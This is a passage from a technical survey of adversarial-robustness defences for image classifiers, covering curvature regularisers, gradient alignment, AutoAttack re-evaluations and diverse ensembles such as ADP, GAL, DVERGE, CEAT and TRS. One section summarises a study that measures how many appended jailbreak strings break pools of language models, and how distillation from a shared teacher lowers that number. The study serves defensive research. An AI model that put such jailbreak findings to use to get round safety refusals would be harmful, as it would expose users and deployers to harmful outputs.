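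They describe CURE as on par with adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 4 to 7 points. Still, CURE reached more than four fifths of adversarial training's robust accuracy without training on the loss of any adversarial example, which is good evidence that low curvature causes much of the robustness. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from the loss's higher-order shape or from poorly chosen settings for h and γ. Settings do seem to matter, since CURE came within about 3 points of adversarial training (45.4% against 48.8%) under a stronger attack when Qin and colleagues retrained it with their own network and training schedule.

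CURE checks curvature in only one direction and at one distance, so it could leave high curvature elsewhere. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average curvature over random directions also fell during training. They also attacked the larger network with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs instead of using backpropagation. The network kept 44.5% accuracy, so SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD, as expected if the model's gradients were not misleading.

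### Penalising departures from a straight line

Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Qin and colleagues proposed, searches the whole budget for the point where the straight-line approximation is worst:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

(This γ is a measurement, unrelated to the penalty strength in CURE.) The definition leads directly to a bound on any attack within the budget:

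| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The first term on the right is the change that the slope predicts, and the second is the largest error in that prediction. LLR penalises both:

min over θ of E[ L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇L(x) | ]

where δ* is the perturbation at which the approximation is worst. Qin and colleagues proved that, for common losses and under a quadratic approximation, a small γ on a correctly classified picture also limits the slope term. In practice, including the slope term still raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

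The main CIFAR-10 test used a budget of 8/255 and a wide 40-layer network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The strongest attack tried each wrong label in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack on any wrong label | Attack on each wrong label in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
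| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. LLR's lead over ordinary adversarial training appeared only under the stronger attack, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for adversarial training and 2.1 points for LLR. Qin and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network may have been masking its gradients slightly.

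On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. LLR used two gradient steps to search for the worst point, while adversarial training used 30. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, because trying all 1,000 labels would have taken days. The test covered only 1,000 images.

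LLR depends on how well that search works. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on the γ penalty had 1.6% robust accuracy with one search step and 44.5% with two, while adversarial training with two steps still had 0%. Qin and colleagues used 15 steps for their best CIFAR-10 result, so a short search saves computation mainly on ImageNet.

LLR also failed at a larger budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, where it kept 6.1% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training's 6.3%. Its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues think this budget is too large to be a sensible target, because some perturbations visibly removed objects or added parts of new ones. But 16/255 is the usual budget for transferred attacks on ImageNet, so LLR offers little assurance against these attacks.

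### Keeping single-step training from collapsing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used smoothness more narrowly, to prevent catastrophic overfitting. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at a picture and at a random point within the budget. An alignment of 1 means the gradient points the same way at both, so FGSM's single step is likely to go in a good direction.

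In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 around the 23rd epoch. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The same collapse occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters (small patterns of weights that the network slides across the picture). One of the four had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplifies faint noise, and its weights had grown large. Deleting that filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so they penalised poor alignment directly:

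Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. Their method, GradAlign, adds λΩ to the loss on FGSM examples.

They also explained Wong and colleagues' finding that a random first step helps FGSM training. The random step makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of that length. At the step size Wong and colleagues recommend, the average length matches that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.4% robust accuracy and the random version 45.6%, so the randomness itself seems unimportant here. Plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached only 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse.

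The next table compares GradAlign with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and no early stopping. The attack was 50-step PGD with ten random starts, and each figure is an average over five training runs:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random step | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a gradient-size penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM with CURE's penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
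| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At the smaller budget, each of the three penalties prevented the collapse, and the choice of penalty hardly mattered. At the larger budget, results with the gradient-size penalty varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 11 points), while the other two penalties were stable. CURE's penalty gave lower robust accuracy than GradAlign but 3.9 points more clean accuracy, so the gap in robust accuracy may partly reflect a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose GradAlign's λ using the test sets, which could slightly inflate its results.

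GradAlign needs FGSM training to make a model robust. The cosine does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the loss can be steep, or become increasingly steep in one direction, without increasing the penalty. The penalty makes FGSM's direction reliable, but training on FGSM examples is still needed to lower the loss in that direction.

GradAlign is also unnecessary where no collapse occurs. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign brought no clear gain in robust accuracy. FGSM training with a random step did collapse at 6/255, to 0.1%, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. There were too few ImageNet runs to explain the difference.

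### Stronger attacks and transferred attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last is the Square query attack. A picture counts as fooled if any of the four succeeds. They ran the test on published defences, including CURE and LLR, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it on GradAlign. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

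| Method | Originally reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28×10 | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 44.5% |

Under AutoAttack, CURE and GradAlign lost about as much of their reported accuracy as adversarial training did. Of the 49 non-randomised models tested, 13 lost more than 10 points, and only LLR lost none. Qin and colleagues had originally evaluated LLR with an attack that took more computation than AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks by at least 4 points on LLR and both CURE networks, so there is no sign that gradient masking was protecting them.

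But LLR did not keep its lead. In the same test, adversarial training with careful early stopping scored 53.4%, and a version with extra training data scored 59.5%. These models did not all use the same network, so the comparison with LLR is approximate. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences were all variations on adversarial training.

None of the main experiments on CURE, LLR or GradAlign tested transferred attacks. Their white-box results still suggest a rough lower bound on accuracy under such attacks, because the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transferred one with the same budget. If AutoAttack comes close to the best white-box attack, LLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would stay near or above 52.8% whatever source model an attacker used. It would probably be higher, since the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in PubDef's tests, whose loss should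 also be fairly smooth, kept 68.8% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, about 20 points less than PubDef.

### Flatness in the weights

The word "smooth" can also refer to how the loss changes when the weights change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v)

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ is its largest allowed length. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes SAM as adversarial training on the weights instead of the inputs. A related method, adversarial weight perturbation, changes both the inputs and the weights during adversarial training.

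Flatness in the weights and flatness around each input are connected. A network's first layer multiplies the picture x by a weight matrix W. Changing the picture by δ has the same effect on that layer's output as changing W by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖², since both add Wδ. A loss that is flat under every small change to the weights must therefore also be fairly flat around that picture. But SAM uses a single weight change that raises the average loss over a batch, while an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each picture, so the average loss can be flat in the weights even when the loss is steep around individual pictures.

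*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) compares SAM with a penalty based on an estimate of how quickly the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input grow in size from one order to the next. The penalty gave about the same accuracy as SAM and a flatter function around the inputs. The experiments used MNIST and Two Moons, a toy set of two-dimensional points, so they don't show whether the penalty would work on a large image classifier.

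Unlike the earlier regularisers, the 2026 attribution paper aims for stable explanations. Attribution methods show which pixels a model relied on, often from the input gradient, and a small change to the picture can completely change the explanation. The paper proves a link between the stability of these explanations and curvature in the weights. It recommends relying on ordinary training, which already limits that curvature to some extent, because explicit penalties on input derivatives require a lot of computation.

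*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports nearly state-of-the-art robust accuracy on ImageNet from the oldest of these methods, penalising only the size of the gradient on clean pictures. This worked on modern architectures, including vision transformers, but depended critically on smooth activation functions. A likely reason is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump just outside the piece that contains the picture, where the penalty has no effect. With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes continuously, so a penalty at the picture also limits the gradient nearby. Some early failures of gradient penalties may therefore have come from the networks researchers used.

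## Training several models to fail on different inputs

Smoothing is meant to keep the loss low everywhere near a picture. Other methods leave each model with some small harmful perturbations, but train a group of models so that these perturbations differ between models. The defender deploys the group as a model ensemble, usually by averaging the probabilities that its members give to each label.

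Suppose three members each assign an image a 0.9 probability of being a dog, and an attack lowers the first member's probability to 0.05. The average is still 0.62, so the ensemble still classifies the image as a dog. Training the members separately does not provide this protection, because they tend to share weaknesses. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 test of twelve MNIST networks, attacks on a single member fooled the ensemble almost as often as attacks on all twelve.

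### Attacks on one member and on the whole ensemble

Researchers often judge these methods by the transfer rate between members, which is the share of adversarial examples computed on one member that also fool another. This rate covers attacks aimed at a single member, but a real attacker would target the whole ensemble, either by attacking its averaged output directly or by transferring an attack from other models.

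Attacking the average is no harder to set up than attacking one network. If pₖ is the probability that member k gives to the correct label, and Lₖ is that member's loss, the gradient of the ensemble's loss is:

∇L = Σₖ wₖ ∇Lₖ, where wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

In the example above, the fooled member has a weight of 3% and the other two have 49% each, so the attack automatically shifts to the members that still classify the input correctly.

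Pushing the members' gradients apart weakens this attack, but by less than one might expect. If K members have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, a step along the sum of the gradients raises each member's loss 1/√K as much as an attack on that member alone would. That is 58% for three members and 35% for eight, which can still be enough to fool them all if an attack on a single member raises its loss many times more than needed. To rule out a small step that raises every loss at once, the gradients must oppose one another enough that some weighted sum of them is zero. Even then, this rules out such steps only near the original image.

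### Spreading the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make the members of an ensemble disagree about wrong labels while agreeing on the right one. If an attack on an image of a dog makes two of three members give "cat" a probability of 0.95, the average for "cat" is at least 0.63 and the ensemble is wrong. If one member gives 0.95 to "cat" and another gives 0.95 to "truck", each of these labels may average only 0.32, and "dog" can narrowly win with 0.33.

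Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong labels and scales this list to length 1. The K lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is:

ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume that the lists span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists match and 1 when they have no wrong label in common. Training then minimises:

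Σₖ Lₖ − α·H(F) − β·log(ED)

Here F is the ensemble's averaged prediction, and H(F) is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out across labels. α and β set the strength of the two terms. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term, because the best solution is then for every member to assign probability 1 to the correct label, leaving none for the other labels.

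With both terms, the best solution divides the wrong labels among the members. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each picture, so each of three members would get three. For a picture of a dog, one member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while another also gives 0.7 to "dog" but spreads the remaining 0.3 over "plane", "truck" and "cat". The method is called "adaptive" because the division can change from picture to picture.

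The penalty uses only the predictions on clean training pictures, so it may not make the members fail differently under attack. A member that assigns slightly more probability to "frog" on a clean picture won't necessarily predict "frog" when the picture is attacked, and the objective doesn't prevent one perturbation from making every member predict "cat".

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks (ResNet-20s) on CIFAR-10. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), ADP kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Its clean error was also slightly lower, at 6.56% compared with 6.78%. But the entropy term alone gave 26.8% accuracy under attack, so about 20 of the 24 points gained did not need the diversity term. By itself, the entropy term acts like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to predict the correct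 class with slightly less than full confidence. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term also made the members more diverse, so the comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.3% with a budget of 0.01. Pang and colleagues think that with 99 wrong labels, the probabilities become too small for the penalty to work well numerically.

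ADP gave little protection against longer attacks. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) retrained it and attacked it with 50-step PGD from five random starts. Accuracy was 9.3% at a budget of 0.01, where Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4%, and 0.4% at a budget of 0.02. At a budget of 0.03, between 60% and 70% of attacks on one member also fooled another.

At a budget of 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that ADP may be masking its gradients.

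*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also re-examined ADP, and Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that such ensembles are still far from robust. One of its general lessons is that attack tricks that each lower accuracy by a few points can bring an already low accuracy close to zero. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original evaluation of ADP did not include an adaptive attack from outside the ensemble, which should fail if ADP really reduced transfer. Yang and colleagues transferred attacks from ordinary ensembles without adapting them to ADP, and these left a three-member ADP ensemble with 0.6% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.02.

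### Pushing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised the thing that the first-order account of transfer says should matter, the alignment between the members' input gradients. They wanted to lower the largest cosine between any two members. A maximum is awkward to train on because it isn't smooth, so they replaced it with a soft version, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

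GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ·GAL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method also needs a different activation function. With ordinary ReLU, many entries of the input gradient are exactly zero, so many of the products in the cosine are zero and provide no training signal. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values.

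GAL has two limitations. First, its soft maximum only weakly favors the most aligned pair of gradients. If three pairs have cosines of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, the most aligned pair gets only 49% of the pressure, and the pair that is already well separated still gets 22%. Second, three or more gradients cannot all point in opposite directions. The largest cosine among K gradients can be no lower than −1/(K−1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.14 for eight, so adding members brings GAL's best case closer to right angles.

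Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL against an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data, and who trains a separate five-member ensemble as the source. They also tested ensemble adversarial training and a combination of the two. These are the results for five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
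|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

GAL alone helped a good deal at the smaller budget but hardly at all at the larger one. Ensemble adversarial training did much better at both, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. Adding GAL to ensemble adversarial training gained another 7 points at the smaller budget and almost 16 at the larger, so this table supports using GAL as an addition.

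Yang and colleagues' tests were less favourable to GAL. In a three-member ensemble, two members remained extremely vulnerable to attacks on each other, and more than 80% of the attacks on the first fooled the second. A penalty applied across all the pairs could easily leave one pair like this, though nobody has tested that explanation. Accuracy under transferred attacks at a budget of 0.03 also fell as the ensemble grew, from 39.8% with three members to 33.3% with five and 21.7% with eight. The geometry suggests why larger GAL ensembles might gain little, but not why they should get worse. Under white-box attacks at the same budget, all three ensembles had less than 1% accuracy.

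GAL measures the models' gradients only at the clean image, and these gradients can become more aligned a short distance away. Later theory, covered in the next section, shows that separating gradients limits transfer only if the losses are also smooth.

### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' method, measures the weaknesses that models share by producing examples of them. It builds on Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis that networks rely partly on "non-robust features". These are patterns that help predict the label, but people cannot recognise them and small changes can erase or imitate them. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features.

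Take a picture x of a dog and an unrelated source picture x_s of a ship. DVERGE changes the ship slightly until one layer of member j responds to it as it does to the dog:

x′ⱼ = argmin over z of ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fⱼ(z) is the output of the chosen layer. The result still looks like a ship, but member j probably labels it "dog". If another member also labels it "dog", the two share a weakness.

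Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding each member for giving "dog" a high loss on such a picture. That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They instead train each member i to give the source picture's own label y_s, "ship" in this case:

min over θᵢ of E[ Σ over j ≠ i of L(θᵢ, x′ⱼ, y_s) ]

Training starts from members that have already had ordinary training, and then runs as follows:

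1. At the start of each pass through the data, choose a layer at random.
2. For each batch, draw a second batch of source pictures and compute the altered pictures on every member, with ten PGD steps.
3. Update each member once on the pictures computed on all the others.

This resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that the attacks are crafted against the other members, which keep changing. Because no member trains on attacks against itself, each can keep some non-robust features as long as the others use different ones, which helps preserve clean accuracy.

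Yang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five or eight, both well above the test budget of 0.03. In their tests, a picture counted as correct under transferred attacks only if the ensemble got all 30 versions of it right. These came from three source ensembles and included momentum, diverse-input and skip-gradient attacks. In a harder version, the attacker trained the source ensembles with the same defence as the target. The next table gives the accuracies of three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03:

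| Training | Clean | Transferred from ordinary ensembles | Transferred from copies of the defence | White-box, whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not tested | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | not tested | 44.1% |

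In the three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the attacks on one member fooled another, but an attack on all three together almost always succeeded. Adding members helped, unlike with GAL. With eight, accuracy rose to 10.7% under white-box attacks and 65.0% under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles. But an attacker who trained copies of the defence cut that 65.0% to 32.0%. This result is a reason to run the equivalent test on PubDef, which nobody has done.

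DVERGE shows no sign of gradient masking. Its white-box accuracy was far below its accuracy under transferred attacks, and running the white-box attack for up to 1,000 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### Why low transfer between members is a poor guide

Two side experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that DVERGE resists outside attacks partly because it makes each member harder to attack individually, not only because it reduces transfer between members. In one experiment, they always used the same layer to compute the altered pictures. Deep layers gave the lowest transfer between members, but accuracy against outside attacks at a budget of 0.03 was 32.8% and 37.3%. Two shallower layers gave 50.7% and 50.2%, about the same as choosing layers at random. Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that the shallow layers had made each member harder to attack.

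The other experiment varied the training ε. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 in a five-member ensemble left one pair of members with a high transfer rate, as 79% of the attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth. Accuracy under attacks from outside the ensemble still rose from 57.2% to 66.5%. White-box accuracy at a budget of 0.01 fell from 48.9% to 42.3%, so the high transfer rate within that pair may have mattered more against an attacker with access to the weights.

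DVERGE may work partly as a form of ensemble adversarial training. It trains its members to correctly label images perturbed on other networks, with perturbations larger than the test budget. That would protect against attacks transferred from outside the ensemble whether or not the members end up with different weaknesses. An experiment that kept the perturbed images but removed the pressure on members to differ would help settle this, though DVERGE's objective makes the two hard to separate.

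Plain adversarial training of the whole ensemble was still better than DVERGE at larger perturbation budgets. With three members, DVERGE was ahead under transferred attacks at a budget of 0.01 (83.2% compared with 76.3%), behind at 0.02 and far behind at 0.03. Its advantage is clean accuracy, which was 14 points higher. In PubDef's evaluation, DVERGE was even less robust to attacks from public models.

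Combining DVERGE with adversarial training is a compromise between the two. With eight members, the combination had 85.0% clean accuracy, compared with 79.4% for adversarial training alone. Under transferred attacks, it was about 2 points more accurate at a budget of 0.03 but 6 points less accurate at 0.07. Its white-box accuracy at 0.03 was 8 points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute the compromise to limited capacity, since a network that uses more of its capacity for diverse non-robust features has less left for robust ones.

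### Masking in "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The way an ensemble combines its parts can also mask its gradients. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, builds its ensemble inside one network. It feeds in the picture at several resolutions with added noise, and combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. The defence had held up against several strong attacks. Attacks on it also produced noise that resembled the target class, which many people would take as a good sign.

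*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the defense's randomness and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. An attack using standard adaptive techniques, with perturbations of up to 8/255, cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Gradients that make sense to a person can therefore still be of little use for constructing an attack.

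A bug in the earlier version of the evaluators' report made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed, so they had to correct their claims. The figures above come from the corrected version, which also includes results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

### Training harder where the members disagree

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which uses disagreement between ensemble members but is not designed to increase it. CEAT adversarially trains the deployed ensemble, unlike the similarly named 2017 method, which uses static source models.

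With three members a, b and c, a picture that b and c both get right is usually safe, whatever a does. If they disagree, a has the deciding vote. CEAT therefore gives such pictures more weight when it trains a. It attacks the whole ensemble to get x̃ from a clean picture x, then adds this term to a's ordinary loss on x̃:

exp( μ·|h_b(x̃) − h_c(x̃)| ) · |fₐ(x̃) − fₐ(x)|²

Here h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c give to the correct label, and fₐ is a's full list of probabilities. The second factor penalises a for changing its prediction under attack, and the first increases that penalty when b and c disagree. The first factor is 1 when h_b and h_c are equal, and 33 when μ = 5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. A second term, with strength λ, protects clean accuracy by penalising a when its prediction on the clean picture is far from the correct label. It is also weighted by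 disagreement.

Li and colleagues compared CEAT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using three ResNet-20s and a budget of 0.031. All of these ensembles included some form of adversarial training, so their accuracies are far higher than those of plain ADP, GAL and DVERGE:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
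| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| CEAT (λ = 1, μ = 5) | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

FASTEN, a 2023 method, was the strongest of the earlier methods under attack. ADP again lost the most under the stronger attack, dropping almost 10 points from PGD to AutoAttack. Li and colleagues report that CEAT also resisted transferred attacks best.

Most of CEAT's lead came from its basic training set-up, in which each member has its own optimiser and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble. With this set-up alone, Li and colleagues' ensemble kept 56.4% accuracy under PGD, more than any of the earlier methods. Adding both penalties raised this to 58.4%. Weighting pictures by disagreement, the collaborative part that gives CEAT its name, added less than a percentage point, bringing accuracy to 59.3%. Li and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these intermediate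 versions.

Using four members or three networks of different depths raised CEAT's AutoAttack accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

### How many attacks does it take to break a group?

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure between transfer rates, which describe one input computed on one model, and ordinary robust accuracy, which allows a new attack on every model. The paper covers pools of separately deployed models, but the measure is also relevant to a defender choosing members for an ensemble.

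Their systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of inputs that together fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models. Suppose one input fools five models in a pool of eight, a second fools two more, and a third fools the last. If no two inputs could fool all eight, SAR for the full pool is 3/8. A low value means the models share weaknesses, which is the "vulnerability monoculture" of the title.

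Finding the smallest number of inputs that together fool every model is computationally intractable in general, so a greedy algorithm estimates it. The algorithm attacks all the models at once with a single input, removes the models that input fools, and repeats with the rest. If a joint attack fools none of them, the algorithm attacks a single model instead. The resulting count is an upper bound, since a better attack or a better choice of inputs might need fewer.

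The first experiment compared three pools of 20 MNIST networks. One pool varied only the random starting weights, another also varied the training data and regularisation, and the third varied the architecture as well. At a budget of 0.05, the third pool needed substantially more attacks than the other two. This supports the common advice to mix architectures, at least on an easy dataset.

The 20 varied networks were then trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network, a procedure known as distillation. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed, so testing each network separately would not have revealed the difference.

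The same happened with language models, where an attack is a string of text added to a harmful request, and a model fails if it complies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned two pools on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus. These are the average numbers of attacks needed to break every model in the pool:

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
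|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The average number of attacks needed to break half of the six-model pool fell from 1.22 to 1.01. One input was then nearly always enough to fool half the models, which could deadlock a majority vote.

In a third pool of ten small models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% during fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Some of the fall in SAR therefore probably came from the models becoming individually weaker rather than more similar. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison pool in which each model had a different teacher, so it isn't possible to tell from their results how much of the fall came from sharing a teacher.

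## Combining different gradients with smoothness

GAL pushes the members' gradients apart but puts no limit on how quickly those gradients change as the picture changes. Transferability Reduced Smooth training (TRS) tries to control both. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, derived it from a theorem about when attacks transfer. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who developed DVERGE.)

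### Why right angles are not enough

In the worked example from the first section, the target's gradient was (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.1. Suppose the source's gradient is now (0.2, 0.2, −0.2). Its dot product with the target's gradient is 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0, so the two gradients are at right angles. The attacker follows the signs of the source's gradient and uses δ = 0.1 × (1, 1, −1). The straight-line formula predicts that the target's loss will rise by 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.

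Suppose the target's loss now has a curvature of 4 along δ. The squared length of δ is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, so the curvature adds ½ × 4 × 0.03 = 0.06 to the loss. This equals the white-box step's gain in the original example, where the loss had no curvature. A curvature of 1 would add only 0.015.

Curvature also changes the direction of the target's gradient during the attack. If δ lies along one of the Hessian's perpendicular directions, the gradient at the end of the step is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) + 4δ = (0.7, 0.3, −0.2). If the source's gradient stays the same, the cosine between the two rises from 0 to 0.88, a change that GAL's penalty would not capture.

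Zhuolin Yang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two decision boundaries nearly coincide but are at right angles to each other almost everywhere. This is possible only if the boundaries are jagged. Because they are so close together, a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other too.

### A bound on how often attacks transfer

The theorem counts an attack as transferring between two models, F and G, if both classify the clean picture correctly and both get the attacked picture wrong. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, it gives:

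Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

The symbols are:

- ξ_F and ξ_G, the two models' average losses on clean pictures
- ℓ_min, the smallest loss that either model has for a wrong label on any clean picture
- B, a limit on the length of both models' gradients, for any picture and label
- S, the largest cosine between the two gradients, for any picture and label
- β, the smoothness of both losses, as defined earlier

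The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

The square root comes from the angle between the gradients. Any perturbation must make at least half that angle with one of them. For that model, the slope raises the loss on the correct label by at most εB√((1 + S)/2), and curvature adds at most ½βε². The loss on the wrong label can fall by at most εB + ½βε². The attack can fool this model only if these changes close the gap between the two losses, so the model's loss on the clean picture must be at least as large as the denominator. If the model's average loss is ξ, then by Markov's inequality this holds for at most a fraction ξ/denominator of pictures. Adding the fractions for the two models gives the bound.

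Here are some values for invented models with ξ_F = ξ_G = 0.05, ℓ_min = 4 and ε = 0.5:

| S | B | β | Bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 2 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 0 (right angles) | 2 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9.6% |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 34% |

Making aligned gradients perpendicular lowers the bound only slightly, because the factor in brackets falls from 2 to 1.71. Halving the gradients' size helps more, and high curvature can make the bound nearly useless. The bound in the first row also holds for two copies of one model, where every successful attack transfers. It therefore limits white-box attacks too, and most of the protection in these examples comes from each model being hard to attack.

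### Strong assumptions

The bounds S, B and β must hold for every image and label. If the gradients point in the same direction for even one image, S equals 1, however much they differ elsewhere. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no finite β because its gradient is discontinuous.

The theorem also requires the perturbation to be small. In the table's second row, doubling ε to 1 makes the denominator negative, so the theorem gives no limit. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture is larger still, with a Euclidean length of 1.74. Smaller B and β would in principle allow larger perturbations.

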